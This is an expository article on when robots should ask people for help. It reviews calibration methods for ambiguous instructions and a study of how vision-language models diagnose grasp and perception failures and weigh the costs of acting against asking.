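In a test on skin conditions, which dermatologists often disagree about, Stutz and colleagues calibrated one version on the majority's labels with a coverage target of 72 percent. When they checked its prediction sets against the doctors' full range of opinions, coverage fell short by 10 percent on average. Their own method eliminated this shortfall.

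A household robot would still face the problem that the guarantee is an average over all tasks, so the prediction set for a given task may leave out plausible labels. Suppose 80 percent of instructions are clear and the robot always covers them, while the other 20 percent are ambiguous, like "a few blocks". If the robot always assumes "three" and is right for 60 percent of the ambiguous instructions, its coverage is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92 percent. It meets a 90 percent target without ever asking how many blocks the person wants.

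The shares also don't show why people's answers differ. If a 60–40 split comes from people who each insist on a particular number, the robot should ask, but if they don't care and picked one only because they had to, it should proceed without asking. When an example has several correct labels, Stutz and colleagues divide the probability equally among them, so one person who would accept either number looks the same as two people who firmly disagree.

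### When more than one option will do

When several options are acceptable, KnowNo calibrates on the one the model ranks highest. But if someone would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite and both drinks pass the threshold, the set has two options, and the robot still asks which one to bring. The method also needs a definite list of acceptable options, so it can't represent disagreement between people about what belongs on the list.

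In a longer task, the acceptable options form a tree. A robot that has to pick up three blocks in any order has six valid sequences, and each choice changes what can come next. Calibration scores only the branch that follows the highest-ranked acceptable option at every step, so Ren and colleagues need the person to choose that option too. Picking a different block is still correct, but it puts the robot on a branch that the calibration didn't score.

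Better labels would help with both methods. Researchers could ask people whether two blocks would be all right and whether three would, instead of asking them to choose one number. The robot can act if nearly everyone accepts both, but it has a reason to ask if each person accepts only one.

### What a robot can tell the person after a failure

Unlike the furniture robots, which know which leg they need, a robot that has just dropped something may not know why, so it first has to decide whether it needs a person at all. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) study this choice by simulating failures and setting the cause of each. In one group, an object slips from the gripper because the grip is weak, the object is heavy or its surface is slippery. In another, the robot can't find its target because, for example, the target is behind something or the light is dim.

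The researchers trained classifiers to identify the cause from different sensors. For dropped objects, measurements of force and grip gave 99 percent accuracy, but camera images gave no more than 55 percent. For targets the robot couldn't find, images gave 91 percent. Part of this difference comes from the simulator, which doesn't show an object's weight or the strength of a grip in its images.

If the same holds outside the simulator, a robot that sends a remote helper only a video of the dropped object may omit the most important evidence. It could instead report that it gripped with normal force and that the object began to slip as soon as it left the table. Pathak and Krishna didn't test human observers. People might do better than the classifiers, especially since a real camera can show an arm sagging under a heavy load.

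The robot should also check its own sensors before it interrupts anyone. In a test of only 35 failures, six fairly small vision-language models received the force data as ten lines of text, and four of them identified the cause more accurately than always guessing the most common one. Those four were right 46 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the guess.

To decide between acting and asking, Pathak and Krishna compare expected costs. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. A scripted helper names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives a useless reply 15 percent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the costs are

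act = 11 − 10p

ask = 6 − 1.5p

The two are equal when p is about 0.59, so a robot should ask if its diagnoses are right less often than that. The models didn't follow this rule. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, asked after every failure, whether a question cost 1 unit or 10.

The researchers analysed questions from two models, and none was an open question about what had gone wrong. Each was meant to confirm or rule out a particular cause, usually the model's current best guess. This did no harm in the experiment because the scripted helper's answer doesn't depend on the question and usually names the true cause. But a person who hears "Was the object too heavy?" may just say "no", which still leaves two possible causes.

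The helper's wording had a large effect too. In the main test, the replies closely matched the robot's list of possible causes. Pathak and Krishna then reworded them less directly without changing the information. For a partly hidden target, "it's tucked behind the other thing" might become a remark that only half of it is visible. The table shows how often each model chose the right cause after asking.

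| Model | Reply matches the robot's list (%) | Reply hints at the cause (%) | Reply describes what a bystander saw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 78.8 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (8B) | 70.7 | 68.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 75.3 | 69.1 | 65.4 |

Two of the models lost 25 points or more when the reply only hinted at the cause. One interpreted the remark about the half-visible target as meaning that the robot didn't recognize the object's name. In CoIN, by contrast, the robot did equally well with answers from people and from a model, but both were describing a picture they had been given.

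Stronger models would probably understand more of these replies. A robot could also confirm its interpretation before acting, for example by asking, "So something was blocking my view?" Pathak and Krishna recommend a cycle of asking, interpreting, confirming and checking the result, but their experiment ends after a single reply.
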